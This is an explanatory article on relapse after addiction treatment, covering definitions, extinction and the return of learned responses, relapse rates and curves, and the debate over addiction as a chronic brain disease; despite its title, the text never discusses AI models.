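# Addiction relapse after treatment: cues, stress, old settings and the comparison with retrained AI models

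## What relapse means, and how learned responses come back

In addiction research, relapse is a return to regular or harmful drug use after a period of abstinence. It is common after treatment for alcohol, tobacco and opioid problems, and researchers often judge treatments by how many patients relapse. Explanations of relapse draw heavily on the psychology of learning. Since Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs, experimenters have known that a learned response can fade and then return, and they have identified several conditions that bring it back.

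An invented patient makes the terms easier to tell apart. Daniel finishes a four-week residential programme for alcohol and goes home sober. On day 19 after discharge, he runs into a friend he used to drink with and has one beer with him at their old bar. He drinks nothing for the next ten days, then has six beers on day 30. From day 49, he drinks every day.

### Lapse, relapse, remission and abstinence

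Abstinence means no use at all. Daniel's ended on day 19 with a lapse, a single episode of use during an attempt to abstain. The daily drinking from day 49 is a relapse on almost anyone's definition. The weeks in between are harder to label, and researchers label them in different ways:

- Researchers who count any drink would date the relapse to day 19. *Examining circadian rhythm dysregulation using actigraphy among treatment-seeking individuals*, which followed outpatients for 28 days with drinking diaries, applied this rule.
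- Researchers who wait for a heavy drinking day would say day 30. In *Effects of 10 add‐on HF‐rTMS treatment sessions on alcohol use and craving*, a trial of magnetic brain stimulation, a heavy day meant more than 60 grams of alcohol for men and 40 for women. Six ordinary beers hold about 84.
- Smoking researchers often want seven consecutive days of smoking. That is the threshold the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco suggests, according to Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues (2023), in *Within-person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*. Carried over to Daniel's drinking, it gives day 55.

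The same man therefore has three possible relapse dates, up to 36 days apart, depending on the definition. If follow-up stops at day 28, he counts as relapsed under the any-drink rule but not under the other two, so a relapse rate means little unless the reader knows which threshold was used.

Studies of addiction define relapse in many ways. In *Variety in alcohol use disorder relapse definitions*, Sliedrecht, Roozen and colleagues (2022) found 101 definitions of relapse or remission in 251 papers on alcohol, and another 70 papers gave no definition. The most common definition, used in 87 papers, was any drinking. Only five papers stated how many days of abstinence had to come before a relapse. In the 61 smoking studies that Perski and colleagues reviewed, definitions of a lapse were mostly consistent, but definitions of relapse varied. Five studies used "relapse" for any smoking after the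 quit date, which most of the others would call a lapse.

Sliedrecht and colleagues report that definitions of relapse based on heavy drinking generally predict long-term outcomes better than those based on any drinking. They would rather drop the yes-or-no verdict, though, and track amounts, symptoms and quality of life. Perski and colleagues object to vague wording such as "a return to regular smoking" but concede that numerical cut-offs risk being arbitrary. The most useful practice is probably to record both the first drink and the first binge, as the researchers did in *Cue reactivity and its relation to craving and relapse in alcohol dependence*, so that readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

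Remission depends on the diagnostic criteria and only indirectly on drinking. The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, lists eleven criteria for a substance use disorder, and a person who meets at least two within twelve months has the disorder. The criteria cover loss of control (taking more than intended, failing to cut down, craving), damage to work, relationships and health, use in dangerous situations, and the physical signs of tolerance and withdrawal. A person is in early remission after meeting none of the criteria, except possibly craving, for at least three months but less than a year.

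Sliedrecht and colleagues point out that under DSM-5, remission ends when drinking causes problems again, not when someone has a drink. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 is stricter and reserves full remission for people who abstain. Someone who has had a glass of wine on Saturdays for two years without trouble is therefore in remission under DSM-5 but only in partial remission under ICD-11. Such people are not rare, according to *Continued drinking is common, but risky for individuals in remission*. Daniel never reached remission under DSM-5 because he was abstinent for less than three months.

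### Signals, acts and extinction

Addiction involves two kinds of learning. In Pavlovian learning, a signal comes to predict an outcome. For twenty years, Daniel heard the click of a bottle cap a few seconds before he tasted alcohol, and now the click alone can make his mouth water and make him want a drink. In operant learning, an act produces the outcome. Daniel walks to the bar, orders and gets alcohol, which makes him more likely to go there again. Animal experiments on addiction usually combine the two. In the method described in *The Plasticity of Extinction*, a rat presses a lever to get a drug such as cocaine and comes to associate a light or tone with the drug's effects.

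Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the outcome stops coming. The experimenter sounds the tone and gives no food, or disconnects the lever from the drug pump, and after enough repetitions the animal stops responding.

Abstinence differs from extinction, though people easily confuse the two. For extinction, Daniel would have had to hear bottle caps without then drinking beer, but he heard none in the residential programme. He went home with much of what he had learned about alcohol never extinguished, so the experiments below show what can happen even after more thorough treatment than most patients get.

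### Four ways back

Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, described four ways an extinguished response can return. Most of the experiments behind them used fear of electric shock or the expectation of food, and a minority used drugs.

**Spontaneous recovery** is the return of an extinguished response after time alone. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) describe Pavlov's example in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*. His dogs salivated to a metronome that came before meat powder, and stopped once the powder no longer came. After a break of minutes to hours, they salivated to the metronome again. The effect grows with the delay. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* cites an experiment in which rats were tested at intervals of up to 14 days after extinction. The rats showed more fear the longer they had waited, even though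 they had spent the time undisturbed in their home cages.

**Renewal** is the return of an extinguished response after a change of setting. A rat learns in one chamber that a tone means shock, loses the fear in a second chamber, and is afraid again back in the first. The fear also returns, though less strongly, in a third chamber where the rat has learned nothing, so leaving the place of extinction is enough to revive it. Long extinction gives little protection. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats heard the tone with shock eight times and then alone 84 times. The fear had vanished after about 20 presentations of the tone alone, but it still came back in the original chamber. Rats that press a lever for heroin and cocaine also show renewal, and so do people, though more weakly. In one study, students afraid of spiders had a single session of exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on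 a patio, and were tested a week later. Those tested in the other location regained about 30% of the distress they had lost, compared with 7.5% for those tested in the same location.

**Reinstatement** is the return of an extinguished response after renewed contact with the outcome. After extinction, the experimenter gives the rat a few shocks with no tone, and the next day the tone frightens it again. In Bouton's laboratory, this happened only if the rat had received these shocks in the test chamber, which suggests that it had learned to expect shock there and interpreted the tone accordingly. With drugs, the equivalent of the shocks is a small dose. Addiction researchers use the word more broadly, for a return of extinguished drug seeking after a dose, a cue or a stressor.

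**Faster relearning** appears when the signal and outcome are paired again. Rabbits that had learned to blink at a signal, and then lost the response, relearned it significantly faster than rabbits new to the signal learned it. But after many extinction trials, rats can relearn a fear or a taste aversion more slowly than they first learned it.

Bouton's explanation of fast relearning suggests how a lapse can turn into a relapse. During the original training, pairings of signal and outcome tend to come close together, so the animal learns the response in a context that includes other recent pairings. When pairings resume, the first few recreate that context and bring back the old response. Similarly, people who smoke many cigarettes in quick succession may learn that one cigarette will be followed by more. If Daniel used to drink in long sessions, his first beer was also an old cue for a second.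 This is an extrapolation from animals, and Daniel went ten days without drinking after that beer, so one drink does not automatically lead to another.

### Does extinction erase anything?

The Rescorla-Wagner model, an older and influential theory of conditioning, treated extinction as unlearning. Training strengthens an association, and omitting the outcome weakens it towards zero. *The computational nature of memory modification* calls this the model's main weakness, because once an association reaches zero, nothing is left that could recover. A rat learns nothing new about tones and shocks by waiting two weeks or being moved to another chamber, so if its extinguished fear then returns, it must have kept at least part of the original learning.

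On Bouton's account, the animal learns a second lesson during extinction, "in this situation the tone is harmless", and keeps the first. The tone then works like an ambiguous word whose meaning depends on the setting. The animal treats whatever it learned second as an exception that holds under particular conditions, so the original lesson carries over to new places and later dates much better than the exception does. On this view, spontaneous recovery is a kind of renewal in which the change of setting is the passage of time.

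The best evidence for this account comes from experiments with reminders. Bouton's colleague Cody Brooks presented a brief cue at various points during extinction, then again just before the test. The cue reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal, as one would expect if the animal still had the second lesson but was failing to retrieve it. Evidence from brain recordings also supports the account. *Rethinking Extinction* (Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues, 2015) describes cells in the amygdala, a region central to fear, that kept responding to the signal after the fear itself had declined. A later review, *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* (2021), concludes that neither Pavlovian nor operant extinction depends substantially on erasure.

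The four ways a learned response can return show that some of the old learning survives, but not that all of it does. Dunsmoor and colleagues note that spontaneous recovery is rarely complete and that the recovered response soon fades again, which could mean that part of the association has been lost. But the same pattern would appear if the newer learning were stronger, and in 2015 researchers had no positive sign of erasure to look for. It is also uncertain whether all four have the same mechanism. In studies cited in *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, damage to the hippocampus could abolish renewal and spare reinstatement, while damage to the fornix, a neighbouring fibre tract, could do the reverse.

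More direct evidence for erasure comes from extinction done soon after a memory is formed or recalled. *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which rats learned to fear a signal and went through extinction between ten minutes and an hour later. They showed almost no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement afterwards. Other researchers waited a day, reminded the rats of the signal once, and began extinction within an hour of the reminder, with similar results; one group reported success with heroin memories. The theory is that a memory is briefly unstable when new, and again when recalled. Both methods have severe limits for someone with Daniel's history. The window after first learning closed decades ago, and in mice the reminder method worked on a fear one day old but failed on one 30 days old. Results with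 the reminder method have also varied between laboratories.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested a different method, which was to give the outcome without its signal. They taught mice that sugar water sometimes followed each of two tones. One group then heard the first tone without sugar, which is the standard procedure. A second group did too, but still got sugar after the other tone, so these mice repeatedly received sugar that the first tone had not signalled. When sugar followed the first tone again, the standard group relearned the link within a few trials. The second group needed about as long as it had taken to learn it originally, and 40% of those mice never relearned it. Giving alcohol without its signal had a similar effect on the response to a tone that had signalled alcohol.

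Jeong and colleagues call this true erasure. The behavioural effect looks solid, but the term may be too strong, because their main measure is the speed of relearning, and Bouton had already reported slow relearning in animals that demonstrably kept the original association. He had also described rats that received shocks without the tone after fear training and later showed less renewal and slower relearning, which he attributed to their getting used to the shock. Jeong and colleagues agree with him that ordinary extinction leaves enough of the original learning for the response to return.

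### Trigger, vulnerability and cause

It is tempting to say that the friend caused Daniel's relapse. Three claims hide in that sentence, and they need different evidence.

A trigger is something present just before use. To show that friends are triggers for Daniel, researchers would compare the days he drank with the days he didn't, since he may have met old friends on many dry days too. A vulnerability is a lasting trait or condition that raises the risk, such as a severe history of drinking or chronic insomnia. Researchers usually look for one by comparing Daniel with other patients. Perski and colleagues call these within-person and between-person associations, and one can exist without the other. For example, people who are often stressed might lapse more than others even if no one lapses on the days when they are most stressed. For 47 of the 63 effect sizes in their review, the studies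 did not report separating the two.

A cause is something whose removal would have prevented the use. The friend was there just before the beer, so he counts as a trigger that day, but if Daniel had already decided to drink that evening, the friend made no difference. When a smoker reports craving and a cigarette in the same entry, either may have come first, so Perski and colleagues suggest the word "correlate" for such cases. They also describe smoking lapses as typically requiring several conditions at once, such as a craving brought on by stress and cigarettes within reach. Removing either one might have prevented the lapse. To find out whether it would, researchers have to remove the suspected cause for some patients, chosen at random, and compare how many in each group go back to using.

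## How many people relapse, and when

Summaries of addiction research often put the relapse rate at 40% to 60%, usually beside similar figures for illnesses such as hypertension and asthma. That number is of little use to someone in Daniel's position because it is given without a drug, a length of follow-up or a definition of relapse. It is also unclear whether the researchers began counting when people tried to stop or only once they had succeeded. In one large set of smoking trials, the relapse rate is 92% when counted from the attempt to stop and below 50% when counted from initial success.

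### Rates by substance

The highest relapse rates come from studies of smokers. *Shape of the relapse curve and long-term abstinence among untreated smokers* (Hughes, Keely and Naud, 2004) reviewed studies of people who quit without treatment. Most relapses came within eight days of quitting, and only 3% to 5% of people stayed abstinent for six to twelve months.

Medication helps, though most people still relapse within a year. In *Modelling continuous abstinence rates over time from clinical trials*, Jackson, McGowan and colleagues (2019) pooled 43 trials of 12-week treatments. They counted only continuous abstinence, so someone who went back to smoking and later quit again still counted as relapsed. The treatments they compared included varenicline, which acts on the brain's nicotine receptors; bupropion, an antidepressant; and nicotine replacement, which includes patches and mouth sprays.

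| Treatment | Abstinent at 12 weeks (end of treatment) | Abstinent at 52 weeks | Share of 12-week abstainers still abstinent at 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varenicline | 45.1% | 22.5% | 49.8% |
| Bupropion | 26.3% | 16.7% | 63.4% |
| Nicotine replacement | 20.8% | 13.0% | 62.5% |
| Placebo | 16.2% | 8.3% | 51.5% |

About 92% of smokers who tried to quit on placebo had either never stopped or had relapsed by week 52. In the same trials, 48.5% of the placebo group who were abstinent when treatment ended had relapsed by week 52. Only the second figure falls within the familiar range.

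The last column can also mislead. Varenicline has the lowest figure there but the best overall result, because it helped far more people reach week 12 without smoking. Varenicline trials also tend to measure abstinence from week 9 instead of from the quit date, so they count people who quit late as abstinent. Jackson and colleagues suspect that these people relapse more often.

The relapse rate for alcohol depends heavily on how relapse is defined. Zywiak, Kenna and Westerberg (2011), in *Beyond the Ubiquitous Relapse Curve*, reanalysed drinking records from 550 patients of American treatment programmes, nearly all of them alcohol dependent, over thirteen four-week "months". Only 26% stayed abstinent throughout, so the relapse rate is 74% if any drink counts. In their last recorded month, 57% were abstinent, so the rate is 43% if relapse means drinking at the end of the year. In that same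 month, 28% were drinking very heavily, meaning at least eight drinks in a day for women and ten for men.

Relapse rates for opioids depend on how long someone has to stop before a return counts as relapse. Xia, Seaman and colleagues (2015), in *Factors affecting repeated cessations of injecting drug use and relapses*, analysed interviews with 405 people in Edinburgh who had injected opioids. They defined relapse as a return to injecting after a break of at least three months. By that definition, 37% relapsed within a year of stopping and 59% within five years. These figures are low partly because the interviewers did not ask about shorter breaks, so a return to injecting after six weeks was not counted. In a Baltimore cohort that Xia and colleagues cite, where a period of occasional use could also count as a break, 86% of breaks ended in relapse within five years.

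Figures for stimulants alone are scarce. *Relapses in Illicit Drug Use Among Probationers* followed drug-tested probationers in Bavaria. Within a year, 5.2% had relapsed to amphetamines and none to cocaine, compared with 10.4% to opiates. These are percentages of the whole cohort, so the cocaine result may only mean that few of the probationers had used cocaine before. Probationers who face drug tests also have an unusually strong reason to abstain.

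More often, researchers group users of different drugs together. Liu, Lu and Xie (2022), in *Tracking Study on the Relapse and Aftercare Effect of Drug Patients*, followed 510 men released from a compulsory detoxification centre in Guangzhou, whose drugs included heroin and methamphetamine. The researchers checked on them after a week, a month and three months, then every three months, and counted any drug use as relapse. Overall, 47.6% relapsed, which is between 40% and 60%, but the rate differed widely between two groups. Of the men randomly assigned to support from social workers after release, 26.8% relapsed, against 56.6% of those without support.

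### A curve that looked the same for three drugs

A single rate also doesn't show when people relapse. For that, researchers draw a survival curve, which shows the share of a group that has not yet relapsed at each point after the start. The curve begins at 100% and never rises, because anyone who relapses is counted as relapsed from then on. Under the any-drink rule, Daniel counts as relapsed from day 19, despite the ten dry days that followed.

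The hazard is the chance of relapsing in the next period among people who have not yet relapsed. Suppose 100 people stop drinking, 20 relapse in the first week and 8 in the second. The hazard is 20% in week one and 10% in week two, because only 80 people were still abstinent when the second week began. In continuous time, if S(t) is the share still abstinent at time t, the hazard is −S′(t)/S(t), the rate of relapse divided by the share still abstinent. If the hazard is constant, that share falls by the same fraction every week, which is exponential decay.

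In *Relapse rates in addiction programs*, Hunt, Barnett and Branch (1971) plotted the share of people still abstinent after treatment for heroin, smoking and alcohol. The three curves looked very similar, each falling steeply over roughly the first three months and then flattening.

Hunt and colleagues interpreted the shape of the relapse curves in terms of learning. The curves resembled those from extinction experiments, in which a response drops quickly at first and then more slowly. On this reading, patients learn to abstain while a programme rewards them for it, and abstinence is the response that fades when the rewards stop. The resemblance is suggestive but weak evidence, since many unrelated processes produce a curve that falls fast and then levels off.

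Nearly forty years later, Kirshenbaum, Olsen and Bickel (2009), in *A quantitative review of the ubiquitous relapse curve*, tested whether one mathematical function could describe relapse across studies. They used 20 treatment studies of alcohol and tobacco, so they did not retest the heroin curve. Of the functions they compared, the log-logistic fitted best:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^β)

Here α is the time by which half the group has relapsed, and β sets the shape of the curve. With α at two weeks and β at 1, half the group has relapsed by week two, two thirds by week four and 80% by week eight. The hazard in this example falls from 0.5 per week at the start to 0.1 per week at week eight. In most of the studies, relapse slowed once people had achieved some initial abstinence. Kirshenbaum and colleagues concluded that the basic shape is uniform, and suggested that accumulated time abstinent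 may drive it, whatever the drug or treatment.

Hughes and colleagues found that relapse curves among untreated smokers differed between studies, even after adjustment to make the final outcomes similar, so it may be too strong to call the curves "uniform".

Jackson and colleagues also fitted curves to their smoking trials. For placebo, bupropion and nicotine replacement, the best fit was a power function, with the share abstinent proportional to t^(−b). Their fitted values for placebo imply that b is about 0.39, so just under a quarter of the remaining abstainers relapse with each doubling of the time since the quit date. The hazard is then about 3% a week at week 12 and 0.7% a week at week 52. For varenicline, a logarithmic curve fitted better. Exponential decay fitted much worse in every group, so the hazard across a whole group of quitters is not constant.

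The power functions explained more than 99% of the variation, but this is less impressive given that Jackson and colleagues had enough data for only three dates after the quit date: 12, 24 to 26, and 52 weeks. They could not tell what happened in the first weeks, when most people relapse. The two reviews are also closer than their different formulas suggest, because the log-logistic curve is almost exactly a power function once t is much larger than α.

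None of these curves shows whether people become abstinent again after relapsing. Zywiak and colleagues point out that someone who has one drink on day 30 and then none for eleven months looks the same on a survival curve as someone who drinks a case of beer every day from day 30. When they reclassified all 550 patients each month, the proportions of abstinent and drinking patients barely changed after the second month, but the median patient switched category twice during the year. From one month to the next, 79% to 89% of abstinent patients and 70% to 78% of very heavy drinkers stayed in their category, compared with only 36% of light or moderate drinkers.

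### Do people become safer, or do the riskiest leave first?

A group's hazard can fall over time even if nobody's own risk changes, as Sutton argued in *Interpreting relapse curves* (1979). People differ in how likely they are to relapse, and those at highest risk tend to relapse first, so the people still abstinent later on are increasingly the ones who were at low risk from the start. A falling hazard therefore doesn't show that each person's risk falls the longer they abstain.

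In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half have a 30% chance of relapsing in any given week and half have a 2% chance, and these chances never change.

| Week | High-risk people still abstinent at its start | Low-risk people still abstinent at its start | Relapses that week | Group's hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 160 | 16.0% |
| 3 | 245 | 480 | 83 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 120 | 461 | 45 | 7.8% |
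| 8 | 41 | 434 | 21 | 4.4% |
| 11 | 14 | 409 | 12 | 2.9% |

By week eleven, the group's hazard has dropped by more than four fifths, but each of the 14 remaining high-risk people still has a 30% chance of relapsing that week. The 409 remaining low-risk people were never in much danger. A counsellor who saw only the last column might tell patients that the danger is mostly over after ten weeks, which would be badly wrong for the high-risk group.

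Vaupel and Yashin (1985) describe the general principle in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, using examples that include ex-smokers and ex-drinkers. A group's hazard is the average hazard of the members who remain in it, and these are increasingly the people at lower risk. The average can therefore fall for a while even if some members' risk is rising. A falling relapse curve is thus compatible with laboratory evidence that the response to drug cues grows during early abstinence.

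The log-logistic function could have fit Kirshenbaum and colleagues' data better even if time abstinent didn't change anyone's risk of relapse. Suppose each person's hazard is constant, but hazards vary across the group in an exponential distribution, with many low values and a few high ones. The group's survival curve is then exactly the log-logistic curve with β equal to 1.

Researchers have compared early relapses with late ones, as Sutton recommended. In *Time-varying effects of smoking relapse predictors*, characteristics that predicted relapse soon after quitting no longer predicted it after longer abstinence. The causes of relapse may change over time, but selection could also produce this pattern. If the most dependent smokers relapse first, those still abstinent differ less in dependence, so dependence predicts relapse less well.

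Following the same people through several attempts is more informative, and the Edinburgh data make this possible. Many in the cohort had stopped and restarted repeatedly, and one person had switched 81 times. Xia and colleagues' model gives each person a lasting level of risk, which multiplies a baseline hazard that depends on the time since they stopped. Someone whose lasting risk was one standard deviation above average had roughly twice the average hazard. The baseline still fell over time, which suggests that differences between people don't fully explain why the risk of relapse declines. Compared with the first two months after stopping, the hazard was 38% as high in the second year and 10% as high after that.

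The first two months are a poor reference point, because the interviewers asked only about breaks of three months or more and Xia and colleagues had to estimate when each break began and ended. But the drop of about three quarters between the second year and later years does not depend on those two months. The model also assumes that people's lasting risks (on a logarithmic scale) follow a bell curve. If the cohort included a separate group who were never going to relapse, some selection would remain in the baseline. Dekimpe and colleagues (1998) allowed for such a group in *Long-Run Abstinence After Narcotics Abuse*, a study of more than 800 people who had been through methadone treatment. They estimated whether a person would ever relapse separately from how soon, and found that short-run success did not automatically lead to long-run abstinence.

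Selection probably explains part of the falling risk of relapse, perhaps a large part in the first weeks. The Edinburgh results are the best reason to think that staying off a drug for years also makes a person less likely to go back to it.

### After years of abstinence

Other long follow-ups also find that late relapse is less common, though not rare. Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that about 30% of smokers who abstain for a year relapse within the next ten. They suggest this means their power function may hold over the longer term, but extending their fitted curves by ten years gives a relapse rate of 50% to 60%. Relapse among long-term ex-smokers therefore seems to slow down even more than the curves imply.

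*A 20-Year Follow-Up of New York Narcotic Addicts* (Vaillant, 1973) traced 100 male heroin users who first entered the federal hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, in 1952. Eighteen years later, 35 had achieved stable abstinence, 25 were still using, 23 were dead and the status of 17 was uncertain. Of the 30 men Vaillant had classed as stably abstinent in an earlier follow-up, two later died and one relapsed briefly. He found no further record of drug use for the other 27. None of the 25 men still using had ever gone more than three years without drugs, except during long stays in institutions. Vaillant concluded that city heroin users who go three years without drugs can usually stay abstinent indefinitely.

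In the follow-ups of opioid users collected in *The data for the maturing out hypothesis*, only 19% to 40% of users, depending on the study, reached three years of continuous abstinence. Vaillant's later information came mostly from police files, drug registries and employment records, and he acknowledged that active users could escape the federal narcotics files for five years or more. He searched several sources to reduce that problem, but some relapses could still have gone unnoticed. He also cites a study of rural users in which relapse after long abstinence was not uncommon.

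Hser and colleagues (2001) reported bleaker results from a Californian cohort in *A 33-Year Follow-up of Narcotics Addicts*. Patterns of heroin use across the group remained remarkably stable over the decades, while the number of deaths kept rising. These results are consistent with a falling risk of relapse among those who stop, because a group's level of use can hold steady while some members quit and others start again. But they show that many people never stay abstinent long enough for relapse to become unlikely.

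Deaths also distort the long-run figures. *Long-term outcome of chronic drug use* (2005), a study of 899 drug users in Amsterdam, estimated that at least 27% had died within 20 years of starting regular use. In Edinburgh, 223 people had died before the interviews, compared with 405 in the analysis. If those who died had relapsed more often than the survivors, the Edinburgh rates of 37% at one year and 59% at five years are too low.

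## Is addiction a chronic illness like hypertension or asthma?

*Drug Dependence, a Chronic Medical Illness* (McLellan, Lewis and colleagues, 2000) is the best-known comparison of addiction with other chronic illnesses. At the time, many doctors took the high relapse rate after addiction treatment as a sign that medicine had little to offer. McLellan and colleagues suggested that these doctors were using the wrong standard. Doctors don't expect a month of tablets to cure high blood pressure, so perhaps they shouldn't expect four weeks in a residential programme to cure addiction.

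### The argument

The argument rests on four claimed similarities between addiction and diabetes, hypertension and asthma:

- Genes contribute to a similar degree. In twin studies, the heritability of drug dependence (the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences) is in roughly the same range as for the other illnesses.
- Personal choice also plays a part in all of them. People choose to try a drug, but they also choose how much salt to eat and whether to exercise. Biology affects where those choices lead. For example, people with two copies of a gene variant that makes alcohol unpleasant almost never become alcoholics.
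- The body changes for a long time. Former cocaine users still had impaired dopamine systems three months after their last use, and abstinent users craved cocaine when they watched videos of cocaine scenes.
- Patients are about equally bad at following their treatment, and they relapse about equally often.

| Illness | Heritability | Patients who fully follow their medication schedule | Relapse or recurrence within a year |
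|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.25–0.50 | under 40% | 50–70% |
| Asthma | 0.36–0.70 | under 40% | 50–70% |
| Type 1 diabetes | 0.30–0.55 | under 60% | 30–50% |
| Type 2 diabetes | about 0.80 | no figure | no figure |
| Drug dependence | 0.34 (heroin, men) to 0.61 (cigarettes) | no figure | 40–60% |

McLellan and colleagues concluded that addiction needs continuing care, and that researchers should judge that care by how patients do while receiving it. To show how odd the usual approach was, they imagined a 28-day rehabilitation programme for hypertension. Patients get counselling on diet and exercise, few get medication, and all go home without further monitoring. A year later, only patients whose blood pressure has stayed normal throughout count as successes.

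The comparison with diabetes mixes two diseases. In their abstract, McLellan and colleagues name type 2, which usually develops in adulthood and is strongly linked to weight and inactivity. But their adherence and relapse figures are for adults with type 1, who need insulin for life because their bodies make little or none. A widely copied slide that lists type 1 therefore matches the relapse figure. Mixing the two types weakens the comparison, because type 2 fits the point about personal choice much better but has no relapse rate in the review. McLellan and colleagues also give no adherence rate for addiction, although they report that many patients drop out or ignore advice to stay on medication.

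### Do the relapse rates measure the same thing?

For diabetes, hypertension and asthma, the relapse rate is the share of patients each year whose symptoms return badly enough to need extra medical care. For addiction, it is the share who use at all in the year after discharge. Daniel's single beer on day 19 would count as a relapse, but one salty meal would not count as a relapse of hypertension.

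A return to dependent use would be a fairer comparison. McLellan and colleagues report that 40% to 60% of patients stay abstinent for the year after discharge, and another 15% to 30% use without becoming dependent again. The remaining 10% to 45% return to dependence, a range that overlaps with the one for diabetes but is below those for hypertension and asthma.

The patients were also at different stages of care. Those with addiction had left treatment, often with no follow-up care, while most of those with other illnesses presumably still had prescriptions, even if they took the tablets irregularly. The addiction figure therefore describes what happens after treatment, while the others mostly describe what happens during it. The imagined hypertension programme is an argument against judging addiction treatment by what happens after it ends, but the 40% to 60% figure comes from evaluations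 that do this.

Even identical relapse rates would not show that the illnesses work the same way, because different processes can produce the same rate. For example, an infection that inflames the airways can set off an asthma attack, whereas Daniel had his beer after meeting a friend. McLellan and colleagues suggest that relapse rates are similar because patients follow treatment at similar rates, and they found that poverty, lack of family support and psychiatric illness predict poor results in all these conditions. If they are right, the relapse rates could match even if the illnesses had nothing in common biologically. They acknowledged that an analogy proves little. McLellan repeated the warning in *Addiction as a Chronic Disorder* (White and McLellan, 2008), which adds that many drug problems never become chronic.

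### Genes, choice and the brain

The heritability figures are broadly similar, but they are weak evidence on whether addiction is a disease. Blithikioti, Fried and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating the brain-disease model of addiction* that educational attainment and divorce are heritable too. In the main reply to this argument, *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) compare genes to anatomy, which shapes how a healthy organ works but can also cause disease when it is abnormal. This comparison shows that a heritable condition can be a disease, but not that heritability is evidence of disease.

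McLellan and colleagues discussed choice mostly in relation to how an illness begins. The later dispute is about whether people with addiction can stop. Some clearly respond to incentives, since rewarding patients for staying abstinent reduces their drug use. Even rats with long experience of taking cocaine will readily choose a sweet drink over the drug. Heilig and colleagues accept all this and argue that addiction makes harmful choices more likely without removing the ability to choose.

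The claim about lasting bodily change has become more modest. McLellan and colleagues called the changes "enduring and possibly permanent", but said nobody knew whether they ever reversed. Heilig and colleagues cite evidence that some brain function recovers with abstinence. They also concede that brain scans cannot diagnose addiction, and that most scanning studies cannot show whether brain differences cause addiction because they compare people at one point in time. They rely more on animal experiments, where researchers can control which animals get the drug.

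Whether such changes make addiction a brain disease depends partly on the definition, and Blithikioti and colleagues distinguish two. The narrow definition requires a problem in the brain that doctors can identify independently of the symptoms and that explains them, as in Alzheimer's. They argue that addiction does not meet this definition. The broad definition counts every mental disorder as a brain disease because all mental activity depends on the brain. They consider this trivial, since a divorce also affects mood through the brain and nobody calls divorce a brain disease.

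Stroke patients provide the most interesting evidence for something closer to the narrow definition. Some smokers quit after strokes that damaged parts of a particular brain network, and other studies have linked the same network to several addictions. Blithikioti and colleagues want more research on how reliable and specific this link is. They add that even if the network were well established, doctors would still have to diagnose a mental disorder, because they would need to look at the person's behaviour to know that the network was malfunctioning.

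Levy (2013), in *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, accepts that addiction may always involve brain dysfunction and is often a disease. But he thinks it is wrong to locate the disease in the brain alone, because the dysfunction impairs people only in certain circumstances.

Some neuroscience writing is close to this position. *Fifty years at the addiction bench and bedside* describes addiction as an "acquired adaptive brain state" and recovery as new learning. *Beyond the brain circuit*, a review of addiction neuroscience and treatment, concludes that the brain changes are real but that the brain can adapt again under different conditions.

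Both sides also worry about how the label affects patients. Heilig and colleagues fear that rejecting it will reduce access to treatment. On the other side, *Framing addiction as a compulsive brain disease lowers readiness to change* (Liu, Montgomery and colleagues, 2026) reports that this framing made drinkers less ready to change in two experiments. The paper describes the experiments as exploratory, and the participants were drinkers in general, so the effect on patients may differ.

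### Most dependent people eventually remit

The bigger problem with the comparison is the word "chronic". In *Quitting Drugs*, Heyman (2013) reviewed American surveys of thousands of people from the general population, whether or not they had ever been treated. In three surveys conducted between 1990 and 2003, 76% to 83% of people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug were in remission. Remission meant having no more than two symptoms of dependence for at least a year, so it did not require abstinence. In an earlier survey, which also included people with milder drug problems, 57% were in remission, defined as having no symptoms.

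The largest survey, of about 43,000 people, also asked when symptoms had started and stopped.

| Drug | Time from start of dependence until half had remitted | In remission after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 years | 79% |
| Marijuana | 6 years | 69% |
| Alcohol | 16 years | 40% |
| Cigarettes | about 30 years | 20% |

Anyone who had remitted and then become dependent again by the time of the interview did not count as remitted. Heyman fitted the figures with a simple curve:

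R(t) = A(1 − e^(−rt))

R(t) is the share of people in remission t years after dependence began, A is the share who will ever remit, and r determines how quickly they do. For cocaine, A is 0.98 and r is 0.17, so about 16% of those still dependent remit each year, whether they have been dependent for two years or twelve.

Heyman goes too far in taking the good fit as evidence that quick quitters and lifelong users belong to one population, because a mixed group can also produce a smooth curve. In the same data, half of white users had remitted from cocaine dependence by about year three and half of Black users by year eight, yet the curve for the whole group still fitted well.

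Surveys also miss people, particularly those in prison. Heyman calculated that if the surveys had missed one dependent person for every four they counted, and none of the missing had ever quit, a remission rate of 80% would fall to 64%. For the rate to fall to 20%, the surveys would need to have missed three people, all still dependent, for every one they counted. About one in ten American adults would then have been addicted to an illegal drug at some point, which is hard to believe.

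### The clinician's illusion

Many doctors see addiction as a lifelong illness partly because of the clinician's illusion. This is the mistake of judging an illness by the patients in the clinic, where long-lasting cases are over-represented.

Suppose that 100 people in a town become dependent every year. Ninety of them stay dependent for two years and ten for thirty years. Once the numbers settle, the town has 180 short-term cases and 300 long-term cases at any one time. Only 10% of the people who become dependent have the long form, but they make up 63% of current cases. If they are also twice as likely as short-term cases to be in treatment, they make up 77% of patients. A doctor who judged by her patients could therefore conclude that dependence usually lasts for decades, although it lasts two years for 90% of the people who develop it.

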